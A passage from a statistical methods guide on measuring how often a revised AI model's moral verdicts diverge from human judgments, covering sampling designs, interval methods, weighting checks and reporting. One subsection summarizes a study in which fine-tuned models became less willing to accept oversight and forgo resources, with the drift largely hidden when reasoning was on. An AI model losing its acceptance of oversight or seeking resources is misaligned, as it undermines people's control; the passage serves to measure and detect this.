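It is less clear that unbiasedness was worth the larger total error. When the researchers combined bias and random error into one figure, the model-based estimate with a 10% random share was typically off by 10.5%, compared with 13.1% for a fully random sample and at least 26.8% for adaptive bins. Henderson and colleagues consider a biased estimate unacceptable for many public uses, whatever its total error, because it comes with no guarantee. The comparison also favored the model, which learned from earlier years, while adaptive bins estimated each year afresh. For moral labels, the corrected predictions described in the previous section offer a way to use what a model has learned without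 adopting its bias.

Random selection allows a correction only when the selection probabilities are known or can be estimated well enough to use as weights. In a further test on US census data, the researchers tried Thompson sampling, which adds random noise to each prediction and selects the highest results. Its selection probabilities have no simple formula, so they estimated them by running the selection 1,000 times at each step. About 75% of the estimates were zero, which made weighting impossible.

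Targeting uncertain cases is also different from targeting likely discoveries. One audit selection method added a bonus for tax returns on which the trees in a random forest made different predictions. It audited more high-income taxpayers than selection by prediction alone but recovered no more money, because predictions for high incomes were noisy. A moral surrogate could similarly be uncertain about cases that divide people, and probing those cases may reveal more about human disagreement than about the model's faults.

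The probes did improve later targeting. When the researchers trained the random forest on the random audits alone, it recovered between $1.3 million and $6.2 million less in total. This is a reason for evaluators to include past probes in the surrogate's training data.

Some of the numbers will not carry over. Tax adjustments vary enormously in size, even after the researchers capped the top 1%, whereas every divergence counts once in a drift rate. Targeting is also more valuable to a tax agency than to an evaluator of moral verdicts, because an unnecessary audit harms an honest taxpayer, while a label that confirms agreement takes only a rater's time. Henderson and colleagues suggest content moderation as another application, and it is a closer parallel. A platform wants to remove the worst posts and also to know how common bad posts are. An evaluator could likewise prioritize the most serious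 suspected divergences in her probes, and the exact count would keep the estimate unbiased.

### Learning how far to trust the score

In the designs above, the evaluator sets the uniform share or the steepness of the curve. Two recent methods instead choose the balance from data. Both build on active statistical inference, which uses predictions both to choose cases and to correct the estimate.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, start with a targeted rule $\pi$ and a uniform rule that uses the same number of labels. They connect the two by a path of intermediate rules $\pi^{(\rho)}$, with $\rho = 0$ for fully targeted selection and $\rho = 1$ for uniform. The simplest path is the mixture described earlier, with $\rho$ as the uniform share. The method then picks

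$$\hat\rho = \arg\min_{\rho}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\hat e_i^{\,2}}{\pi^{(\rho)}_i} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of cases in the pool and $\hat e_i^{\,2}$ is an estimate of the squared prediction error on case $i$. This is the part of the variance that depends on the selection rule.

In the example pool, a rule between uniform and fully score-based selection can give a lower standard error than either. The overconfident predictor from the previous section misses 90% of the divergences on unchanged cases, and selecting by its score makes a changed case about seven times as likely to be selected as an unchanged one. With 400 labels on average, the standard error is 1.34 points under this rule and 1.27 under uniform selection with the same predictions. The best rule between them makes a changed case 2.2 times as likely to be selected as an unchanged one, and its standard error is 1.22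 points.

To find that rule, the evaluator needs an estimate of the errors that doesn't come from the predictor's own confidence. Li and colleagues prove that if the targeted probabilities are proportional to $\hat e_i$, the formula always returns $\hat\rho = 0$. The method then checks the score only against itself, so it keeps the targeted rule however inaccurate the score is.

To guard against poor error estimates, the researchers assume that the estimates may be wrong by up to a certain total amount. For each $\rho$, they calculate the variance under the worst errors within that limit, and they choose the $\rho$ with the smallest worst-case variance. A larger limit pushes selection towards uniform. They set the limit by cross-validation on an initial batch of labels, which counts towards the budget.

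They tested the robust method on the Pew survey from the 2020 US election, on census data, and on three collections of text with GPT-4o's predictions and stated confidence. When the initial batch of survey labels was small, targeted selection did worse than uniform selection, but the robust method was never worse than either. As the batch grew, the robust method moved towards targeted selection. On the text collections, it was essentially never worse than the better of targeted and uniform selection, and sometimes better than both.

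In an artificial test with a deliberately misleading score, targeted selection with 1,400 labels gave estimates only as precise as 1,213 uniform labels would, while the robust method's estimates were as precise as those from 1,491. Most of the robust method's advantage over targeted selection came from avoiding a loss of precision equivalent to 187 uniform labels. Its gain over uniform selection was 6.5%.

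The theorem that the method is no worse than either end holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if the method finds the best $\rho$. If an evaluator with a budget of 400 labels starts with 100 random cases, she will find only about eight divergences, which is little evidence for estimating how errors vary across a pool. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a poor choice of allowance can leave selection too close to the score or too far from it. Labels from the previous revision would help with both problems.

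The choice of path matters when some scores are extremely low. The researchers recommend a geometric path, which multiplies powers of the two probabilities, because it gave the best results on the election survey. Unlike the mixture, however, it does not cap the weights. If the score gives a case one ten-thousandth of its uniform probability, the halfway point of the mixture raises this to about half the uniform probability, while that of the geometric path raises it only to about a hundredth, before rescaling. An evaluator who worries that her surrogate will be confidently wrong may prefer the mixture, or can add a minimum probability to the geometric path.

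Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, drop the fixed path. OPAL learns a smooth curve that turns each uncertainty score $u_i$ into a selection probability,

$$\pi_i = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_b \beta_b\, h_b(u_i)\Bigr) ,$$

where the $h_b$ are standard building blocks for smooth curves, called splines, and the coefficients $\beta_b$ are chosen to minimize the estimated variance within the budget. The problem is convex, so ordinary software finds the best curve reliably. Cases with similar scores get similar probabilities, which limits the effect of a single bad score. The curve can also flatten out where scores are very low, without the evaluator having to fix a uniform share.

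Most of the experiments estimated an *odds ratio*, which compares how common something is in two groups. On 19,596 chest X-rays, OPAL estimated the odds ratio for an enlarged heart in patients under and over 40. Its estimate was nearly as precise as one from three times as many random labels without predictions. A harder test compared rates of one type of breast cancer between Black and White women, using a classifier that missed many cancers of that type. Selecting half the labels in proportion to uncertainty and half uniformly was almost no more precise than using the same number of random labels without predictions, but OPAL still improved precision, particularly with larger budgets.

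On 2,300 news headlines about global warming, starting from a language model's stated confidence, OPAL with a fixed rule outperformed the half-uniform mixture, even when the mixture was updated as labels arrived. In simulations with poorly estimated scores and groups of unequal size, both the mixture and uniform selection with predictions gave wider intervals than labels alone, while OPAL was still more precise. However, OPAL did much better with accurate scores. In one simulation, OPAL with about 2,000 labels was as precise as 3,500 random labels when it knew the true uncertainties, and as precise as 2,750 when it had to estimate them.

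These gains probably overstate how much OPAL would improve an estimate of a drift rate. In an odds ratio, the smaller group can contribute much of the error. OPAL could shift labels to the group where they mattered most, while the comparison methods divided them in proportion to group size. Ma and Candès point out that unequal groups therefore inflate OPAL's apparent advantage. The drift rate of a whole pool is a single average, for which stratification already achieves much of the possible improvement. OPAL is more promising for questions that compare groups, such as whether the model diverges from people more often on medical cases than on family quarrels.

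Small budgets can also make the intervals unreliable. In an experiment on protein structure, the 90% intervals from both OPAL and the half-uniform mixture sometimes contained the true value less than 90% of the time. This undercoverage disappeared only at about 500 labels, more than our evaluator has. OPAL also sets no minimum selection probability, but she could add one without making the optimization problem harder to solve, since a floor on $\pi_i$ is a linear constraint on the coefficients.

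Both methods choose the balance that is best for the estimate and give no weight to finding divergences. An evaluator who also wants to find them should select more of the suspicious cases than the methods recommend, up to her limit on the standard error. She can also choose her probes first, count the divergences among them exactly, and use robust sampling or OPAL to audit the remaining cases.

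## Computing intervals, checking the estimate and comparing revisions

An estimate from 400 labels typically differs from the pool's true rate by a percentage point or more, so the evaluator should publish an interval with it. A *95% interval* is calculated by a method designed to capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The share of intervals that actually contain the true rate is the method's *coverage*. The usual interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that estimates are normally distributed (bell-shaped).

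### Stratified and weighted intervals

For a stratified sample, she puts the observed divergence rates into the variance formula:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_h \left(\frac{N_h}{N}\right)^2\frac{\hat r_h(1-\hat r_h)}{n_h}} .$$

One sample from the example pool has 26 divergences among 65 changed cases and 17 among 335 unchanged ones. The changed stratum contributes 0.08² × 0.240 / 65 = 0.000024 to the variance, and the unchanged stratum contributes 0.92² × 0.0482 / 335 = 0.000122. The standard error is the square root of their sum, 1.21 percentage points. With an estimate of 7.9%, the interval runs from 5.5% to 10.2%.

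For a weighted sample, she multiplies each loss by its weight and averages the products. The standard error is the standard deviation of the products divided by the square root of the number of labels. Suppose she draws half her cases uniformly and half from the changed cases, which gives each changed case a weight of 0.148 and each unchanged case a weight of 2. If 400 draws include 86 divergences on changed cases and 9 on unchanged ones, the products add up to 30.7. The estimate is 7.7%, with a standard error of 1.5 points and an interval from 4.8% to 10.6%. The same calculation works approximately with LURE weights, although, like the bootstrap, it ignores the dependence between draws.

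These intervals cover only the error from sampling cases. Rater error can shift the whole interval without widening it.

### When the normal approximation fails

The formula fails if the sample contains no divergences, because the standard error is then zero and the interval is 0% to 0%. At the example's drift rate, a random audit of 30 cases would find no divergences about 9% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals fail on small benchmarks. They simulated models with accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1 and tested each on sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, normal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also had poor coverage. The researchers recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which performed well at every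 size. For an observed rate $\hat r$ from $n$ labels, with $z = 1.96$, the Wilson limits are

$$\frac{\hat r + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} .$$

For 17 divergences in 335 unchanged cases, the normal interval is 2.7% to 7.4% and the Wilson interval is 3.2% to 8.0%. To combine strata, the evaluator multiplies the distance from each stratum's rate to its upper Wilson limit by the stratum's share of the pool, then squares the results and adds them. The square root of the sum is the distance from the overall estimate to its upper limit. The same calculation with the lower Wilson limits gives the overall lower limit. In the example, the combined interval is 5.9% to 10.7%, which extends further above the estimate than below it.

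A stratum with no observed divergences needs an upper bound on its divergence rate. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ random labels is $(1-r)^n$. This falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$, so if 300 random labels include no divergences, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. A stratum of 9,200 cases could therefore still contain about 92 divergences, which would add 0.92 percentage points to the pool's drift rate. The same bound applies to any rare kind of divergence that the evaluator looked for and did not find.

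Weighted estimates can fail even when the sample contains many divergences. With a uniform share of 0.1, which gives each unchanged case a weight of 10, about 16% of samples of 400 contain no divergence on an unchanged case. In those samples, the estimate is around 3.2% and the normal interval runs from about 2.8% to 3.6%, even though the true rate is 7.8%. Such a sample would still contain about 145 divergences on changed cases, so she could not detect the problem from the total count.

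### Effective sample size

A common summary of how unequal the weights are is the *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_m w_m\right)^2}{\sum_m w_m^2} .$$

The effective sample size equals the number of labels when all weights are equal and drops toward 1 when one weight dominates (*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, 2025). For 400 draws from the example pool, it is about 216 with a uniform share of 0.5 and 44 with a uniform share of 0.1.

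The formula can mislead because it uses only the weights. The Neyman sample of 65 changed and 335 unchanged cases has an effective size of 381, yet it estimates the drift rate as precisely as about 500 random labels would. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) argue in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the formula's derivation needs so many assumptions that the result is hard to defend even as a reasonable approximation. The effective size is better treated as a warning about uneven weights than as a measure of precision.

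*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a version by the statistician Art Owen that multiplies each weight by the size of the outcome. For a drift rate, both sums then include only the divergent cases. In the half-uniform sample, the 95 divergences have an effective number of 25. With a uniform share of 0.1, a sample with 145 divergences on changed cases and 2 on unchanged ones has an effective number of about 5, because the 2 divergences on unchanged cases supply 61% of the estimate. A rule often found in textbooks is to use a normal interval for a proportion only when there are at least ten events, and ten is a sensible minimum for this effective number too.

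Some researchers use "effective sample size" to mean the number of uniformly drawn labels that would give an equally narrow interval. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, report gains of up to fivefold by this definition when they used older models' results to choose benchmark questions. A reader needs to know which definition a report uses.

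### Clipping and normalising weights

An evaluator with a few very large weights can *clip* them, replacing every weight above some limit with the limit itself. This reduces variance but always biases a drift estimate downward, because losses are never negative and clipping only shrinks their weights.

If she clips the weights of 10 to 5 in the design with a uniform share of 0.1, the standard error falls from 3.4 points to 1.7. But divergences on unchanged cases now count half as much, so the estimate averages 5.5% instead of 7.8%. The combined error falls from 3.4 points to about 2.9. Clipping might be acceptable for a single internal decision, but averaging monthly measurements won't remove the bias, and an interval that ignores it will be centred too low.

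*Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) gives Ionides's rule, which sets the limit at the average weight times the square root of the sample size. With 400 labels and an average weight of 1, the limit is 20, which would change nothing in this design. A gentler alternative, Pareto smoothing, fits a curve to the largest weights and replaces them with values from the curve. The fit also gives a number, $\hat k$, for how heavy the tail is. According to *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide for gravitational-wave researchers, the bias should be negligible when $\hat k$ is below 0.5, results need care between 0.5 and 0.7, and estimates above 0.7 are unstable or badly biased. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) adds that the ordinary effective sample size is unreliable when $\hat k$ exceeds 0.5.

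These methods are most useful to people who can't control how their data were collected. But an evaluator sets her own selection probabilities, so she can prevent extreme weights by raising the uniform share before labelling starts.

*Normalising* means dividing the sum of the weighted losses by the sum of the weights instead of the number of labels, which keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%. It adds a small bias that disappears as the sample grows, and its effect on variance depends on the quantity being estimated. In the half-uniform design, normalising barely changes the standard error of the drift rate, which goes from 1.51 to 1.52 points. If the evaluator estimated the 92.2% agreement rate directly, normalising would reduce the standard error from 4.8 to 1.5 points. Most labels would then have a nonzero outcome, so random variation in the total weight would affect the unnormalised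 estimate much more.

### Checks that need no new labels

The evaluator knows several facts about the pool exactly, and her weighted sample should reproduce them. The weights should average about 1, and in the half-uniform design their average should lie between roughly 0.91 and 1.09 in 95% of samples. The weighted share of changed cases should be the known 8%, give or take 0.7 percentage points. She can run the same check on topic, text length or any other feature recorded for every case.

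She needs more than one such check. Suppose she forgets that both the uniform and the targeted half of the draws can produce a changed case, and weights each draw by the rule that produced it. Uniform draws then get a weight of 1 and targeted draws a weight of 0.08. The weighted share of changed cases still averages 8%, so that check passes. But the weights average only 0.54, and the estimated drift rate averages 5.5%.

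An error that affects only the divergent cases could pass both checks, so the evaluator can test the whole calculation with a simulation. She invents a label for every case in the pool, with divergence on 40% of changed cases and 5% of unchanged ones, and runs her selection, weighting and interval code 1,000 times. The estimates should average 7.8% to within about 0.1 points, and between 93.6% and 96.4% of the intervals should contain 7.8% if the true coverage is 95%. The invented divergences must be more common where selection is more likely, because if they were spread evenly, an unweighted average would also recover 7.8% and the test would miss a failure to weight.

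She should then repeat the simulation with more divergences planted among the cases her surrogate rates as safe. The estimates should still average the new planted rate, but the coverage may fall, and the size of any fall shows how far she can rely on the interval if the surrogate is wrong. Wu and colleagues checked the coverage of their intervals by repeated simulation on labelled data, with 1,000 runs on most datasets.

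### Comparing a model with itself

In a *null test*, the evaluator runs the revised model twice on the pool and applies the whole procedure as if the two sets of verdicts came from different versions. The verdict change rate between them measures how much disagreement comes from randomness in the model's answers. The measured net drift should be zero apart from sampling error, and 95% intervals should exclude zero about 5% of the time.

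The test needs no new human labels if the existing ones come from a sample of the whole pool, because the same labels can be used to score both runs. If the runs disagree on 2.5% of cases, 400 random labels give a standard error of about 0.8 points for the measured net drift.

Repeat disagreement varies widely between models. In the supplement to his study of yes–no bias, Huang sent identical moral questions to three models at different times. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time, after 3 to 14 days, but its average stance barely moved because the changes in individual answers largely cancelled out. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average changed by 0.001, with an interval from −0.024 to +0.026.

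A verdict change rate of 8% would therefore be well above the repeat disagreement of 1.2% for Sonnet 4.5, but below the 14.4% that occurred for Luna without any announced revision. An evaluator could reduce this noise for a model like Luna by taking the majority answer over several runs.

### A calibrated drift instrument

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, by Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University (October 2026), builds the null test into a general procedure. Kaplan measures changes in a model's "disposition", such as its willingness to accept oversight or to pass up chances to gain resources. An AI classifier, not a person, labels each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. He defines "drift" as the change in the share of acceptable answers between two versions of the model, so it resembles net drift measured against a fixed written standard.

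He tested two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason before answering, while Llama 3.1 8B has no reasoning phase. To create drift of known strength, he trained copies of each on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The self-interest test had 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, and every model answered all of them twice.

In 40 null comparisons on self-interest, the two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 points, and 2 intervals excluded zero, as expected by chance. The classifier caused only 2% to 16% of the variability, and randomness in the models' answers caused most of the rest. More questions would therefore improve precision more than a better classifier. Answers to paraphrases of one question resemble each other, so Kaplan resampled whole questions to calculate the intervals. Treating paraphrases as independent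 would have understated the variance by up to a factor of three. An evaluator who draws a moral scenario and labels all its rewordings has to resample whole scenarios for the same reason.

Kaplan also reports the smallest drift that each comparison would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. This was about 3 to 11 points for self-interest, depending on the model and its settings, and 11 to 23 points for the 35 harmful requests. By the same rule, the smallest detectable net drift in the example pool is 1.1 points with all 400 labels on changed cases and 3.9 points with a random sample. When a comparison detects no drift, Kaplan gives the smallest range around zero that contains its 90% interval, to show how much drift might remain undetected.

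His most important result concerns reasoning. The table shows the change in acceptable answers on self-interest, compared with a copy of Qwen trained only on correct medical advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At a harmful share of 75%, the model passed with reasoning on, and the estimate was precise enough to show that any change was within about 3 points of zero. With reasoning off, the same weights showed a drop of 30 points. In a separate experiment, allowing up to 256 tokens of reasoning (about 200 words) removed about four-fifths of the drift at this share.

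The model does not appear to have been hiding bad intentions, since its written reasoning was acceptable about as often as its answers. Kaplan suggests that training on answers without reasoning may have changed mainly the model's direct replies, or that reasoning restores the effect of its original safety training. Reasoning also moves every version's score towards the top of the scale, which makes differences smaller, but this can't account for a gap of 29 points.

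The experiments used two small models and deliberately harmful training, and most shares of harmful data had only one training run. Readings with reasoning on could also vary by about 3 points between servers. That variation is far too small to explain the gap at 75%, but it is unclear how often ordinary revisions of larger models would produce such a gap. An evaluator of moral verdicts can check for one by running the model over the pool in both modes, with reasoning on and off, and scoring both sets of verdicts against the same human answers. If the labelled sample covers the whole pool, adding the second mode requires more model runs but no more human labels.

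### Changed behaviour under an unchanged name

A model can also change between measurements without an announced revision. Huang repeated part of his moral test on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August 2026, seven weeks after the first run in June. He used the same model name, settings and matching questions, 768 trials in all. Anthropic, the developer, says it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but that the surrounding software that serves the model can change.

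With reasoning off, the effect of option order roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the effect of asking for approval instead of opposition stayed at −0.273. The model also refused two veterinary dilemmas that it had previously answered. At a low reasoning setting, the average length of the reasoning text fell from 279 characters to zero.

The drop in the order effect was measured on only 11 matched groups of questions, so its size is imprecise, although two larger comparisons gave similar reductions. The cause cannot be determined from these data. One measure changed by half while a closely related one stayed the same, so a single summary can miss a change.

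Huang advises researchers to collect some matching answers again before they combine data from different dates. An evaluator can do this without human labels. Before she compares a new revision with stored verdicts from an old one, she can rerun the old model on a few hundred pool cases and check whether its new verdicts differ from the stored ones more often than its verdicts usually differ between repeated runs.

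### The same cases or new ones

The estimate of net drift from changed cases compares two versions against the same human answers. A developer who measures drift every few months also wants to know how the drift rate changes from round to round, and each round may have its own human answers. The evaluator can draw new cases each round or keep a fixed *panel* of cases.

With 400 random labels and a rate near 7.8%, each round's estimate has a standard error of 1.34 points. If the samples are independent, their variances add, and the change between two rounds has a standard error of 1.34 × √2 = 1.90 points. On a panel, a case that diverged last time will often diverge again, so much of the sampling error cancels. If the losses in the two rounds have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the change is

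$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}} ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the losses. At a correlation of 0.7 it is 1.04 points. Fresh samples would need about 1,330 labels per round to match that. A correlation of 0.7 means that about 4.3% of cases switch between agreement and divergence. The revision in the example pool switches 8%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, so a panel would give a standard error of 1.41 points.

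The panel's advantage over fresh samples also depends on reliable labels. If the evaluator collects one new answer per panel case each round, and raters disagree with the majority 10% of the time, the standard error of the observed change is 2.3 points for the panel and 2.6 for fresh samples. Reusing the old answers avoids this noise and adds no labeling cost, but it can't detect a change in people's judgments.

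A panel becomes misleading if the developer trains on its labels or uses them to choose between models. Drawing fresh cases each round avoids this problem and gives a more precise long-run average, because a panel carries much of its sampling error from one round to the next. The average rate over two rounds has a standard error of 0.95 points with fresh samples and 1.24 points with a panel if the correlation between rounds is 0.7.

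Human opinion may change too. If the evaluator collects new answers on the panel and has kept the old model's verdicts, she can separate the effect of changed opinions from the effect of the revision. Suppose the old model diverged from people's January answers on 9.4% of cases and from their June answers on 10.4%, while the revised model diverges from the June answers on 7.8%. Changes in people's answers raised the rate by 1.0 point and the revision lowered it by 2.6, so it fell by 1.6 points overall.

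A changing pool requires a similar separation. If a developer adds 2,000 new cases with a divergence rate of 15% to the example pool, the drift rate rises from 7.8% to 9.0% even if the model stays the same. The evaluator can put the new cases in their own stratum and report the rate for the original 10,000 alongside the rate for all 12,000.

Replacing part of the panel each round is a reasonable compromise. She keeps a share $k$ of the cases and draws the rest afresh from the pool. She then calculates the change separately from the kept cases and from the replaced ones, and averages the two results with more weight on the more precise one. With the best weights, the variance of the change is

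$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n\,[1-(1-k)\rho]} .$$

| Share of cases kept | Standard error of the change, $\rho$ = 0.7 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.90 points |
| Half | 1.29 |
| Three quarters | 1.14 |
| All | 1.04 |

Keeping half the panel is only a quarter of a point worse than keeping all of it, and no case has to stay for long. The new cases also help check for leakage, because without it the model should diverge from people about as often on new cases as on kept ones. But with 200 cases in each group, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of 2.7 points, so a single round would reliably detect only gaps of about 7.5 points or more. Smaller leaks would show up only over several rounds, which is a reason to keep panel cases secret from the developer until they leave the panel.

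### Looking before labelling is finished

An evaluator may want to check the interval as labels arrive and stop once it is narrow enough or clearly above her tolerance. An ordinary 95% interval has 95% coverage only if the number of labels is fixed in advance. If she checks it at five equally spaced points, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is about 14%. Stopping when the result is convenient can make this worse, because a result that prompts her to stop is more likely than usual to be extreme.

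If she plans only a few looks, she can use wider intervals. Two looks with 97.5% intervals (about 14% wider than the ordinary ones) or five looks with 99% intervals (about 31% wider) keep the total chance of a miss at or below 5%. The same applies to monthly monitoring. With twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% error rate, there would be at least one false alarm in 46% of years even if the model never changed.

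For unlimited looks she needs a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain the true rate at once with 95% probability. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, construct one for auditors who check a company's transactions and want to stop once they know the misstated share precisely enough. Their method imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money for every candidate rate $v$ and bets that $v$ is wrong. For a drift rate, the money after $t$ labels is

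$$W_t(v) = W_{t-1}(v)\,\bigl[1+g_t\,(a_t - v)\bigr] ,$$

where $a_t$ is the PURE term for the latest draw and $g_t$ is the stake, which the gambler sets before seeing the label and keeps small enough that the money can't become negative. If $v$ is the true rate, $a_t$ averages to $v$ and the bets are fair. The chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. The interval at any moment consists of the candidate rates against which the gambler has never reached 20.

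Suppose the evaluator labels random cases and tests a candidate rate of 2% with a stake of 5. Early on, each divergence multiplies the money by 5.9, and each agreement multiplies it by 0.9. If the true rate were 2%, the average factor would be 0.02 × 5.9 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 1. If the true rate is 7.8%, the money typically passes 20 after about 70 labels, which rules out 2%.

*CELEUS* (2026) extends this approach to language models and adds a surrogate's predictions for the unlabelled cases. Its intervals remain valid for weighted selection without replacement from a fixed pool, as long as no selection probability falls below a set minimum. In the experiments, the method reached a target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated cases than the comparison methods. The saving could be smaller for moral verdicts.

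Cases with very low selection probabilities also slow the narrowing of these intervals. One such case could have a very large weight, so the gambler has to keep every stake small. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) identified this problem and inaccurate predictions as the two main obstacles, and found that uniform sampling sometimes beat more elaborate rules. Confidence sequences are also usually wider than an ordinary interval with the same number of labels, so an evaluator whose 400 labels come back in one batch has no reason to use one.

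### What to report

A reader can check a drift rate only if the report gives enough detail to repeat the calculation. It should state:

- how many cases the pool contains, where they came from, when the evaluator fixed the list, and what has changed since the last round;
- the exact versions of the old and revised models, the dates of their verdicts, the prompt, the option order, the reasoning mode and any limit on reasoning;
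- who supplied the human judgments, how many people judged each case, how the evaluator combined their answers, and how often they disagreed;
- the number of refusals and missing answers from people and models, and how the calculation treats them;
- the selection rule, the selection probability of every labelled case, and any cases that had no chance of selection;
- the number of labels and divergences in each stratum, such as 26 of 65 and 17 of 335, or the weight and loss of every labelled case if the weights vary;
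- the formula for the estimate, any clipping or normalising of weights, and the source of any AI predictions, including the labels that trained the predictor;
- the drift rate, the verdict change rate and the net drift as separate figures, with a 95% interval for each one estimated from a sample and the method behind it;
- the number of times the evaluator looked at the results before labelling ended, and the rule for stopping;
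- the average and largest weights, the weighted share of changed cases next to its known value, and the results of the simulated run;
- the result of the null test and the smallest change that the comparison would detect 80% of the time;
- for a comparison between rounds, how many cases they share, whether the human answers are old or new, and whether the developer has had access to any of the labels.
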